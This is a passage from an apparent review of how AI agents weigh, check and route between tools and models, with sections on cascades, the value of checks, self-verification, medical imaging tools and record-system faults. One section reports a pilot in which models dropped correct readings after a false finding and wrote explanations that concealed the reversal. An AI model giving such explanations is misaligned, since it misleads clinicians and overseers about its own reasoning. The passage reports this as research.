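Simulated scores support this account. A third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five sets when the scores had an AUROC of 0.9 and depended only on whether the current model was right. The gain disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared, although the AUROC was still 0.9. The real scores in the best two-model cascades had AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.80.

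### From a cascade to a calling model

The same comparison of costs applies to a calling model, but the numbers it requires are much harder to get. A cascade usually handles one kind of question, has labelled examples, and runs its models in a fixed order. An agent might diagnose a leaf, translate a label and summarise a report in one task, and it often never learns whether any of the answers was right. Chen and colleagues state that *FrugalGPT* needs labelled examples from a distribution like the one it will face. To guarantee an error rate below 1% for each of ten kinds of request, a caller would need at least 3,000 checked answers, even if all of them were right.

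The consequences of an error are also unclear in the middle of a task. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent can often reach its goal by several routes, and that a step that looks sensible may cause a failure much later. The paper scores a weak model's answer without judging whether the step is right. The score is the probability that a strong model would give a different answer, minus the probability that two answers from the strong model would differ from each other.

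Suppose the weak model answers early blight, and the strong model would answer septoria 90% of the time and early blight 10%. The strong model would disagree with the weak model with probability 0.9, and two independent answers from the strong model would differ with probability 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. The score is the difference, 0.72, so asking is probably worthwhile. If the strong model would instead spread its answers evenly over five diseases, including early blight, both probabilities are 0.8. The score is then zero, because the strong model would usually disagree with the weak model but only by guessing.

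Small predictors learn both probabilities in advance from sampled answers, so the caller can compute the score without running the strong model. Noorani and colleagues tested this on agents that called functions and shopped on a simulated website, choosing at each step whether Qwen3-8B or a stronger model should act. At the same rate of asking for help, agents using the score completed more tasks than those using the next-best method that needs no labels. Subtracting the strong model's disagreement with itself helped on the shopping site, where the strong model was very capable. It made no clear difference in the function-calling tasks, where the strong model struggled too, but there were only 40 test tasks.

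The method treats the strong model's answers as correct. If the strong model is confidently wrong where the weak one is right, the score is high and the caller replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If both make the same mistake, the score is low and the caller accepts the wrong answer, although asking the strong model wouldn't have helped.

Other agent systems estimate only the weak agent's risk of failure. *LEASH* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, but acknowledges that asking the stronger agent may not help much when the risk is high, because both agents may struggle with the task.

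An agent that calls a stronger model must also decide how much of its own work to pass on. In *SWE-Router* (2026), a cheap agent takes the first few steps of a software repair, and a trained model uses those steps to predict whether the agent will succeed. If success looks unlikely, the system discards the steps, which it has already paid for, and a stronger agent starts again from the original request. It starts again because a model that reads another's reasoning tends to repeat its mistakes.

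Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* takes the opposite approach. A cheaper Claude model runs the whole task and decides when to consult a stronger one, which reads the shared context and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. According to Build Fast with AI, a website for developers, the advisor raised Claude Sonnet's score on software tasks from 72.1% to 74.8% and lowered the cost per task by 11.9%. It also raised the smaller Claude Haiku's score on a web research test from 19.7% to 41.2%. These models are no longer current, and the scores don't measure how often the cheaper model consulted the advisor at the right moment. The cheaper model can ask for help when it is stuck, but agents often don't notice a tool's silent errors. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code also lists times to consult the advisor that don't depend on noticing a problem, such as before the agent commits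 to an approach or declares a task complete.

Often, no single model is stronger in every case. A general language model may be better than a leaf classifier at identifying magnesium deficiency but worse at telling two kinds of blight apart. The caller therefore needs to estimate each model's accuracy separately for the case at hand. For a protein-structure predictor, there may be no stronger model to ask, so the caller can only accept the prediction, decline it or pay for a test.

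Rough estimates are sometimes good enough. Suppose the caller can estimate only that a tool is right between 60% and 85% of the time on such questions. With the costs in the first example, that is enough to rule out accepting the answer without help, provided the stronger model is right about 95% of the time on them. If the tool's range were 80% to 97%, it would include the threshold, and a few dozen checked answers would help the caller more than a more elaborate rule.

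## When is it worth paying to check an answer?

Before accepting or declining an answer, a caller can pay for a check, such as a second opinion, a laboratory test or a program that looks for mistakes. The caller should compare the price of the check with its *value of information*, which is the expected saving from learning the result before deciding. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites a 1959 work by Schlaifer that measures this value in money. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, and scores a question by how much the reply is expected to improve the agent's final action rather than by how much uncertainty it removes.

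### When a check can change the decision

Suppose again that a wrong diagnosis costs 100 and declining costs 30, and that the leaf classifier's answer is 80% likely to be right. Accepting the answer costs 20 on average, which is less than 30, so without a check the caller should accept. Suppose a check flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Among 100 such diagnoses, it flags 18 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones. If the caller declines whatever the check flags, it saves 70 on each of the 18 and loses 30 on each of the 8. The net saving is 1,260 − 240 = 1,020, so the check is worth buying if it costs less than 10.2 per diagnosis.

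In general, let p be the probability that the answer is right, L the cost of an error and d the cost of declining. Let s be the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and f the share of right ones. For a caller that would otherwise accept, the saving from declining flagged answers is

V = (1 − p) × s × (L − d) − p × f × d.

The check is worth its price c only if V > c. If V is negative, the caller does better to accept flagged answers too, so even a free check has no value.

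A check can greatly change the probability that an answer is right without changing the caller's decision. In this example, accepting the classifier's answer is better than declining it when the answer is more than 70% likely to be right. If that probability starts at 97%, a flag lowers it to 78%, so the caller accepts whatever the check finds. If it starts at 20%, a clean result raises it only to 69%, so the caller still declines.

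High stakes don't guarantee that a check is worthwhile either. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which studies agents that act on stored memories, proves that a check with a given accuracy is useful only within a range of stakes. For the 80% diagnosis, the check is useful only if the loss from an error is between about 43 and 1,110. Below that range, the caller should accept even a flagged answer. Above it, the caller should decline even an answer that passes, because the check misses too many errors.

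### How well models choose their checks

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests whether language models make these choices well. In its 324 scenarios, a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner, help it or pay for a safe alternative. Each scenario states how often the partners succeed, how they may change and what everything costs. This let Chu and Huang find the cheapest choice at each stage by working through every sequence of actions and outcomes.

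In one scenario, a model has three jobs to get done in order: a small job of type X, a job of type Y and a larger X job. It can delegate each job to a partner for free and see whether the partner succeeds, or pay for a backup that always works but reveals nothing about the partner. A software change after the first job may alter the partner's skill at X. If the partner succeeds at the first job, it has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last one. The expected cost of failure is then 3.18, so delegating is better than paying 3.50 for the backup. If the partner fails at the first job, the chance drops to 51% and the expected cost rises to 5.88, so the backup is better. The first result is therefore useful for deciding how to handle the last job, while the result of the Y job is not, because no Y jobs remain and skill at Y is independent of skill at X.

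The table's all-stage accuracy column gives the share of the 324 scenarios in which a model made the best choice at all three stages. The other columns come from 74 scenarios that began with the model choosing whether to test one of two partners. Testing was the best choice in 42 of them and a mistake in the other 32. In 17 of those 32, neither test could lower later costs.

| Model | All-stage accuracy | Needless tests (of 32) | Tests where none could help (of 17) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
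|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 15 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 7 | 5 |

These results somewhat understate DeepSeek's and Qwen's judgement, because an unreadable reply ended a scenario and counted as an error. On the decisions it reached, DeepSeek wasted less than Gemini.

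The seven models together bought a needless test in 108 of 224 chances and skipped a useful one in 21 of 294. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have had no benefit even if they were free, because no result could have improved a later decision. All but one of the 108 tested the partner that was certain to stay rather than the one that might be replaced. Testing the permanent partner has some logic, since the result doesn't go out of date, but the result is useful only if it can affect a choice.

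Other needless tests had some value but cost more than they saved. In a scenario about an archive, a test of one source cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by 0.046. The total expected cost was 10.009 without the test and 10.262 with it. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought the test. Gemini got a good result and made the best choices from there on, so anyone who looked only at its later decisions would have missed the waste.

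The models were worse at spotting information that wasn't labeled as a test. In a route-planning scenario, reserving two advisers' routes cost 1.837 at the first stage, and relying on one adviser cost 1.860. But relying on one showed whether that adviser was any good, while reserving both showed only whether at least one route had worked. Over all three stages, relying on one cost 8.68 and reserving both cost 9.28. Claude Sonnet 5 took the option that was cheaper at first in 14 of 15 such scenarios. Yet it bought the audit in all seven matched scenarios that explicitly offered one, so it seems to have responded more to the word "audit" than to what it would learn.

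Models could react to evidence in the right direction and still make the wrong decision. In one pair of histories, the default contract was best after a partner's success, and a more expensive performance contract was best after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after the success and a guaranteed one after the failure, so they bought too much protection both times. Some models also paid to help the wrong partner. In an assembly task, Sonnet supported the part whose reliability would improve most, although supporting the other part would have lowered the total cost from 14.31 to 12.39.

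To test whether the models go wrong in estimating the probabilities or in acting on them, Chu and Huang reran 24 scenarios and gave the models the exact probability of each hidden state of the partner. Across 396 pairs of valid decisions with identical histories, this corrected 18 mistakes and introduced 10 new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six mistakes and made five new ones. There was little room to improve because most decisions were already right, and some of the changes may be chance because each model ran each scenario only once. Still, giving the models the exact probabilities clearly wasn't enough to solve the problem.

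The most important difference between these partners and real tools is that no classifier comes with a statement that it has a 0.70 probability of being in a good state and succeeds 90% of the time in that state. Few users assign a penalty to each error, either. A caller that doesn't know a tool's reliability also has another reason to test it, because the result adds to the tool's track record and may improve many later decisions. So a model that over-tests in these scenarios might be less wasteful with an unfamiliar tool. The scenarios also list testing as an option, whereas the agents that relayed planted errors had to think of checking by themselves.

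Two other benchmarks calculate what information is worth. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), an agent plans with incomplete records and can question someone who has the missing facts. A solver computes how much worse the plan would be without each fact, and some facts are controls that don't change the best plan. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) includes cases in which looking does harm. This can't happen when a caller is free to ignore what it learns and looking has no side effects.

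### Asking a model to check

The caller can choose from several kinds of check. A useful check must use few enough resources to be worth running, and it must make mistakes in different cases from the tool.

| Check | Typical cost | What it may share with the original error |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same tool again | Another call | The input, the training and the weights |
| Ask another model | Another call, often to a dearer model | The input and some of the training data |
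| The caller solves the task itself | All the work that the call was meant to save | The input, and the tool's answer if the caller has read it |
| Run a fixed test | Often milliseconds, once someone has written the test | Whatever the author of the test overlooked |

Asking the same tool again is usually the weakest of these checks. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision-language models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In the leaf example, a check that flags only 29% of wrong answers is worth nothing if it also flags more than 17% of right ones. The models were lenient partly because the answers were their own. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, the odds that it accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer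 was its own.

When a model that had been wrong worked on the question again, it made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases, even though it couldn't see its original answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that such repeated errors stay as common or become more common as language models get larger.

Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. When a fresh attempt disagreed with the original answer, they had the model turn the disagreement into a question about one visible feature, which another copy of the model answered without seeing either diagnosis. For the gardener's leaf, the question would be whether the tissue between the veins is yellow, not whether "early blight" is correct. This check withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones.

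A different model generally makes a better checker than the one that produced the answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured a checker's benefit as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share of all answers that were right. For the check in the leaf example, that is 97% − 80%, or 17 percentage points. The benefit was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from another model family. It also fell as the two models' solutions became more alike, as one would expect from correlated errors. The reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own work, possibly because they had already checked it while solving the problem.

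Part of the benefit of using a second model may come from choosing a better model rather than a different one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of them. One such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better as a reviewer than Claude was on its own work. Many of the records for the same-model reviews contain no raw output, so the exact gap is uncertain.

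Checking also gets harder as the tool gets better. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models looked for mistakes in mathematical solutions written by models, and all three identified the weakest solver's mistakes more easily than the stronger solvers' mistakes.

If the caller checks an answer by solving the task itself, the check is only as reliable as the caller is at that task. GPT-3.5 could catch a broken calculator because it could do the arithmetic, but Wang and Vemuri's agent was much worse than the graph network at classifying papers, so its own answers were little use for checking the network's. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found the same limit with factual questions, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving one.

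### Turning a silent error into an error message

The caller can sometimes add a rule that some of the tool's wrong answers will break. When an answer breaks the rule, the caller receives an explicit failure instead of a plausible answer. Kraishan's trials showed that agents notice explicit failures far more often than plausible wrong answers.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a verifier for shell commands, the typed instructions that agents use to run programs. Before a command ran, the verifier checked whether the program existed, whether the shell could parse the command and whether the program accepted its options. The first two checks never rejected a valid command, and they caught half of the invalid ones because exactly half of the invalid commands in the test set had a missing program or broken syntax. With the check on options, the verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid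 commands but also rejected 10.0% of the valid ones, because the help pages it relied on were incomplete or hard to parse. The verifier took about 2.5 milliseconds per command.

The form of a request can also determine whether a mistake is visible. When an agent specified an edit by line number and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit silently corrupted the file in 99.1% of trials. When the request instead quoted the exact text to replace, a mismatch stopped the edit and produced an error the agent could respond to. These checks show only whether the software can carry out a command or edit as written, not whether the agent chose the right one.

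Unit tests check more, because they run a program and compare its behaviour with what it should do. Running them is deterministic, but in an agent, another learned model often writes them. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had coding agents write tests for 619 software problems, and ran the tests on 82,579 correct and incorrect repairs. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the incorrect repairs but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. They recognised the original fault and judged every repair correctly on only 9.2% of the problems, and no other model's tests did better. The researchers had removed the easiest problems, so results on ordinary work are probably better.

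In one problem, a web server could not start when its default setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test accepted an incorrect repair because it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. It also rejected a correct repair because it required an error message for an empty list, which nobody had asked for.

The formula for V shows how much the false alarms matter. Suppose 80% of repairs are correct, the costs are the same as before, and the average rates hold for every repair. GPT-5.6-sol's stricter tests would then save only about 0.5 per repair. Claude Opus 4.8's tests would save about 4.7, because they accepted more correct repairs (76.5%), even though they rejected fewer incorrect ones (74.1%).

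Tests written by people can let errors through too, so how far to trust a pass depends on how carefully the tests were written. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench, a well-known collection of software repairs, for problems whose existing tests were too weak. On those problems alone, 28.4% of the repairs that had passed in one version of the collection were wrong, as were 15.7% in another. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) used stronger tests and reports that a review rejected only 4 of the 216 repairs that passed.

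### Physical constraints

Few predictions come with unit tests, but some can be checked against the laws of physics and chemistry. The program PoseBusters tests whether a predicted drug molecule has possible bond lengths and angles, whether rings that should be flat are flat, and whether atoms overlap. It doesn't need the true structure to do this. In *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), a drug discovery agent calls the structure predictor Boltz, PoseBusters runs 12 yes-or-no checks on the molecule, and the agent receives a list of the failed checks.

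These checks find errors that are easy to miss. According to *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026), predictions whose overall shape looks plausible can still contain overlapping chains and reversed chemical centres. But passing them shows only that the molecule could exist, and it may still sit in the wrong part of the protein. The number of checks passed can also mislead. *Blending experimental electron density information to protein-ligand interaction* (2026) uses a version with 22 checks, but two only confirm that the files loaded and six pass automatically because the input contains no water or helper molecules, so only 14 can fail because of the prediction. PoseBusters can also reject accurate predictions, and *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) describes cases where it did so because a bond to a metal ion looked like a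 collision.

For some molecules no reliable automatic check exists. Luthfi, Simpkin and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods*, inspected 900 AlphaFold 3 models of sugar chains, mostly by eye, and found at least one violation in 85.8% of them. Boltz-1x, which steers its predictions away from known violations, reduced this to 22.6%, but nearly all of the remaining errors were misshapen sugar units, which appeared in only 0.9% of the AlphaFold 3 models. Specifying the bonds between the sugars removed the usual violations but deleted an atom from the end of every chain. A test for only the usual violations would have missed both the misshapen units and the missing atoms.

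### Which answers allow a fixed test

Fixed tests work best where an answer is easier to check than to find. Filling in a Sudoku can take a long search, but a program can check a finished grid by reading each row, column and box once. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that language models were also more useful as checkers on Sudoku, logic and mathematics than on factual questions. A program can also check matrix multiplication quickly, although Lu and colleagues class it as a task with no shortcut for checking. To test whether A × B = C, the program multiplies both sides by a random list of numbers and compares the results, which takes far less work than computing the product again.

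For other tasks, even deciding whether a fixed test is possible takes judgement. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check in microseconds whether the disclosure was on time, but a model has to judge whether a conflict is material, which takes seconds. If the system wrongly gives the second question to code, every disclosure that mentions a conflict passes, and nobody learns that materiality was never checked.

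Rhodes asked four models to sort 832 conditions into those that code can settle and those that need judgement. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but poorly on regulations. On the operating rules of an AI agent, all four tended to say that code was enough. Even when all four agreed that code could settle one of these rules, they were right only 83% of the time. The exact rates are uncertain because the models are dated and a language model supplied many of the reference labels. As a safeguard, Rhodes proposes writing the test, changing the facts it depends on and checking whether its result changes as it should.

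The leaf diagnosis allows no fixed test on the photograph, and the caller would have to wait and pay for a laboratory measurement.

When a cheap fixed test exists, the caller should usually run it first, because its result affects whether a more expensive check is worthwhile. Suppose a nearly free test catches half of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one, while a review costs 5 and flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. For an answer that is 80% likely to be right, the review alone is worth 10.2, which is more than it costs. But an answer that has passed the test is 89% likely to be right. Even if the review catches the remaining errors at the same rate, it is now worth only 4.3, so the caller should accept the answer without it.

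## How do agents handle specialist models they cannot easily check?

When a general language model asks a specialist model to interpret an X-ray, it can usually check the reply quickly only by looking at the X-ray too, and it may be worse at that than the specialist. Suppose the caller is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, a classifier is right on 85%, and their errors are independent. By Bayes' rule, the classifier is right in 79% of their disagreements, so the caller should accept its answer. At a hospital where the classifier is right only half the time, its replies can look the same, but it is right in only 40% of disagreements, so the caller should keep its own answer.

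A specialist model's accuracy can vary widely between datasets. In *Mind the Tool Failures*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested six specialist models on several collections of chest X-rays. One of them, CheXagent, was right 80.8% of the time on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital, but 50.2% of the time on VinDr-CXR, which comes from Vietnam.

Specialists no longer always beat general models. Averaged over six collections, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 75.0% and an F1 of 53.0, slightly better than the best specialist, CheXzero, at 74.7% and 51.0. Using the tools still made sense for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the small general model that Gan and colleagues used as the caller, because its F1 was only 25.7 despite an accuracy of 72.9%. Most X-rays don't show any given disease, so a model that nearly always answers "no" can have a high accuracy while missing most cases.

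### Tools that fail on different patients

The six specialists differ in design and training data, and each identified some cases correctly that the others missed. Suppose tool A is right on 80 of 100 X-rays, tool B on 75, and at least one of them on 92. A caller that always uses the better tool gets 80 right, while one that could always pick the right tool for the patient would get 92. Gan and colleagues call this difference the Single-Oracle risk gap. If R is the average loss from errors,

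gap = R(best single tool) − R(ideal choice for each case).

Their evidence for a large gap is weaker than it looks. They count a case as solvable if any tool got it right, but a real caller has to pick the right tool without knowing the answer. The share of solvable cases rises as they add tools. As with the 15 models that took the Colombian law test, the share would also rise if the added tools only guessed.

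Gan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a caller that could call up to six tools at once, read their scores and state a probability that the patient had the disease. The main reward was 1 minus the squared error of that probability, the same error used in the Brier score, so reporting its actual estimate gave the caller the highest expected main reward. Another 0.1 was added if the caller was right when most of the tools it had called were wrong, and 0.1 was subtracted if it was wrong when most of them were right.

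For example, suppose four of the six tools find no fluid around a patient's lungs. If there is fluid, a caller that puts the chance of fluid at 70% scores 0.91 + 0.1 = 1.01, and one that puts it at 30% scores 0.51. If there is no fluid, the first caller scores 0.51 − 0.1 = 0.41 and the second scores 0.91. The bonus for overruling the majority raises the caller's score on average only if the caller is more than 50% sure that the majority is wrong, so it doesn't encourage disagreement for its own sake.

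Gan and colleagues assume that the majority's error rate is fixed when they prove that the bonus reduces errors, but the caller decides which tools to call. It could collect bonuses by calling poor tools and overruling them, though a bonus of 0.1 gives it only a weak incentive to do so.

Training also focused on cases where the tools disagreed, because the caller learns little about which tool to trust from cases they all get right. The table shows percentage accuracy on the two collections used for training and four others.

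| Collection | Used in training | CheXagent | CheXzero | Majority vote | Best tool for each disease | Trained caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Yes | 78.6 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 80.1 | 85.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Yes | 80.8 | 74.6 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 81.0 |
| ChestX-ray14 | No | 50.7 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 66.4 |
| VinDr-CXR | No | 50.2 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 82.2 | 93.5 |
| NIH-Google | No | 74.6 | 78.1 | 83.0 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
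| RSNA | No | 49.2 | 68.3 | 74.5 | 49.2 | 77.2 |

The trained caller did best in every row of the table, although its lead on MIMIC-CXR and VinDr-CXR is too small to be meaningful. Its average advantage over a majority vote was 6.5 percentage points on the training collections and 3.6 points on the four outside collections, so only part of what it had learned carried over. Three of those four use X-rays from the same source, the US National Institutes of Health, so they cover fewer new hospitals than a reader might assume from the table.

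Choosing the best tool for each disease worked well on the training collections but failed badly on RSNA, which tests only for pneumonia. The rule's accuracy and F1 there were identical to CheXagent's, so it had evidently chosen CheXagent based on results elsewhere. A simple vote did 25 points better. Relying on a tool's track record from one hospital can therefore give worse results at another hospital than using no track record.

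The caller made a similar mistake when Gan and colleagues limited it to one tool per case. Its accuracy on ChestX-ray14 was 50.7%, the same as CheXagent's, which suggests that it nearly always called the tool that had done best in training. Its accuracy there was 69.0% when it could call three tools. Average accuracy over three collections was almost the same with three tools (77.6%) as with six (77.8%). Removing the bonus for overruling the majority lowered the average by 0.9 points, and removing the emphasis on cases of disagreement lowered it by 2.2.

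### Choosing between two tools that disagree

Huai, Yang and Li (2026), in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, tested how a model chooses between conflicting tools. The same small Qwen model called two medical models, MedGemma and Lingshu, on 618 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. When the two disagreed and one was right, four methods that had no information about the tools' past accuracy picked the right one 46.6% to 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In one example, the untrained caller chose Lingshu's detailed but wrong analysis over MedGemma's short, correct answer.

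After reinforcement learning, the caller picked the right tool in 63.8% of conflicts. Its overall accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu alone and 69.3% for the untrained caller with both tools. Judging by the percentages, there were about 174 conflicts, and the trained caller chose correctly in about 11 more of them than the best untrained method did. It trained on other questions from the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show how it would do at a new hospital.

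Other systems have the caller look for evidence in the image. In *CXRAgent* (2025), a model compares each tool's conclusion with the X-ray and grades its confidence as high, medium or low. If the grade is low, the system calls another tool with a different architecture. In an example from *RadAgents* (2025), a segmentation tool, which outlines organs, placed the patient's windpipe in the middle of the chest, while a second model found it shifted to the right. The system then retrieved three similar cases. Two had a shifted windpipe, so it concluded with high confidence that this patient did too.

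The evidence doesn't justify that confidence. Two other patients' cases are weak evidence of where this patient's windpipe is, and the system may have judged them similar because it already saw a shift. Remeasuring the windpipe's position after correcting for the patient's rotation would be a more direct check, since the system itself suggested that the rotation had misled the segmentation tool.

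### A false finding after a correct answer

A caller may also abandon its own correct reading. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, asked four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model first answered from the image alone. It then either had access to an image-analysis tool that returned the opposite of the truth or read the same false claim in a message that attributed it to a radiologist. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct first answer.

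| Model | Initially correct cases | False finding from the tool | False finding attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

This was a pilot, and Roy and colleagues had planned to use 251 questions. With 13 to 18 cases per model, each percentage is uncertain by roughly 20 points either way. The difference between the two columns is still too large to be due to chance for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

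This doesn't show that the models trust radiologists more than software, because the two claims were also delivered differently. The tool's finding arrived as structured data after the model had asked for it, whereas the radiologist's claim appeared as ordinary text in the conversation. The models could also avoid the tool's claim by never calling the tool. Sonnet 5 called it in only 8 of its 15 cases, and in those 8 it gave up its answer 37.5% of the time. To separate the effect of the source from the effect of the delivery, Roy and colleagues would need to put a machine's claim in the conversation and have a tool return a radiologist's claim.

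In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test, described earlier, models by contrast adopted far more wrong numbers from a tool than from a user. A model can work out a sum itself, which may make it more willing to contradict the user about arithmetic than about an X-ray.

Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool returned the correct finding or the false one, while Haiku 4.5 did so in only 4 of 20. Opus 5 was mostly ignoring the tool, so its low rate doesn't show that it was good at spotting false findings. Without help, it answered only 72.2% of the questions correctly, the lowest of the four models, so it had the most to gain from a good tool.

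The models' explanations hid these reversals. Opus 5 first wrote that both sides of a patient's diaphragm had a normal dome shape. After reading the claim attributed to the radiologist, it described the lungs as overexpanded and the dome as lost. Someone who read only the second explanation would take it for an independent reading of the image. Across the models and conditions, a judge model found that when models abandoned their answers, their explanations almost never mentioned a conflict with the false finding.

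The three models that had followed the tool most often did so less when they were instructed to verify automated findings against the image. Haiku 4.5's rate, for example, fell from 83.3% to 50.0%. The sample was too small to confirm the effect. People make this mistake too, as in an experiment cited by Roy and colleagues in which wrong AI suggestions reduced very experienced radiologists' accuracy in rating mammograms from 82.3% to 45.5%.

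### Controlling what the answering model sees

In *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026) try to prevent such reversals by keeping doubtful findings away from the model that answers. Each tool's result goes on a "card" with its supporting evidence, such as an outline drawn on the image. A checker compares the cards with the original image and decides which to admit. A separate model, the solver, then answers using the image and the admitted cards. The checker never sees the solver's reasoning or tentative answer, so it can't favour cards that agree with them.

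In the main example, the solver screens photographs of the back of the eye for glaucoma, which enlarges the cup, a hollow within the optic disc. Three tools outline the cup and the disc and calculate the ratio of their heights. When the solver received all three results, 178 of its 400 answers changed from right to wrong.

That figure overstates the harm. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on diseased and healthy eyes, fell only from 63.6% to 62.7%. If the cards had only turned right answers into wrong ones, it would have fallen by more than 20 points, so they must also have corrected many wrong answers.

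The damage depended on how many cards were wrong. The solver was right 83% of the time when all three were accurate, 61% when one was wrong, and less than 50% when more were wrong. Every case had three cards, so the amount of material can't explain the decline.

The theory behind the method puts a value on the cards the solver sees. For a set of cards A, an image x and the correct answer y, it is

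v = ln q(y | x, A) − ln q(y | x),

where q is the probability that the solver gives the correct answer. If a card lowers this probability from 70% to 20%, its value is ln(0.2 / 0.7) = −1.25. A solver that could disregard misleading cards would never lose on average by seeing them, but a language model can't reliably disregard what is in its context.

Filtering could help simply because the solver has less to read, so Zhang, Catalano and colleagues also tested admitting the same number of cards at random. The table shows balanced accuracy for the two imaging tasks and ordinary accuracy for written medical questions, where the cards quoted retrieved passages.

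| Cards the solver sees | Glaucoma | Pneumonia | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 67.6% | 65.0% |
| All | 62.7% | 82.1% | 72.3% |
| A random selection of the same size | 63.7% | 80.3% | 71.8% |
| Only those the checker rejected | 65.9% | 57.9% | 69.7% |
| Only those the checker admitted | 73.0% | 83.7% | 72.9% |

Almost all of the gain on glaucoma came from choosing better cards, since random selection barely helped. On the other two tasks, filtering did little better than showing every card, because most cards were useful and discarding some of them hurt performance.

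The same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, served as both solver and checker. It was poor at diagnosing glaucoma by itself, but it could often tell whether an outline followed the edge of the disc. As checker, it accepted 76% to 87% of the accurate outlines and 19% to 22% of the wrong ones. When it saw only the cards, without the original photograph, it accepted 27% to 31% of the wrong ones. A caller that can't check a specialist's diagnosis may therefore still be able to check an intermediate step, provided the tool returns one. If the tool returns only "glaucoma, 91%", the checker has much less evidence to examine.

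### When the record system fails

Medical agents also depend on software that retrieves and updates patient records. Such a tool can return an old test result or another patient's file, but a program can check for these errors by comparing the record's patient identity, date and status with the request. It can't check in the same way whether a learned classifier found pneumonia where there was none.

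Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested agents on six kinds of record-system fault: changed interfaces, temporary outages, old or incomplete data, records from the wrong patient, conflicting sources, and updates whose outcome was unclear. The MedToolFault benchmark checks both the agent's answer and the final state of the records. Across nine configurations of small open models, agents failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the trials with faults, counting only tasks they could complete without faults.

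MedGuard sits between the agent and the record system. It checks that results belong to the right patient, fetches missing pages and retries failed reads. When it is unclear whether an update went through, MedGuard compares the matching records from before and after. It treats the update as done if exactly one new record has appeared, and tries once more if none has. On the tasks each configuration could complete when there were no faults, MedGuard raised the success rate by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. With Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, simply retrying created 51 duplicate records in 60 trials where the update had already gone through, while MedGuard created none.

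A higher success rate did not always mean safer records. In 202 trials with faults that required an update, forbidden changes fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma but rose from 125 to 174 for Llama and from 22 to 71 for Phi. MedGuard also assumes that a new record becomes visible at once. When Zhan and colleagues delayed the record's appearance, all four models they tested failed all 60 trials.

In another test, MedGuard replaced detailed error messages with a general notice that verification had failed. Qwen3.5 then kept repeating invalid requests, and its successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. Withholding information can help when it keeps a wrong outline from a solver, but here it removed the details the agent needed to fix its requests.

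### Predictors in biology and chemistry

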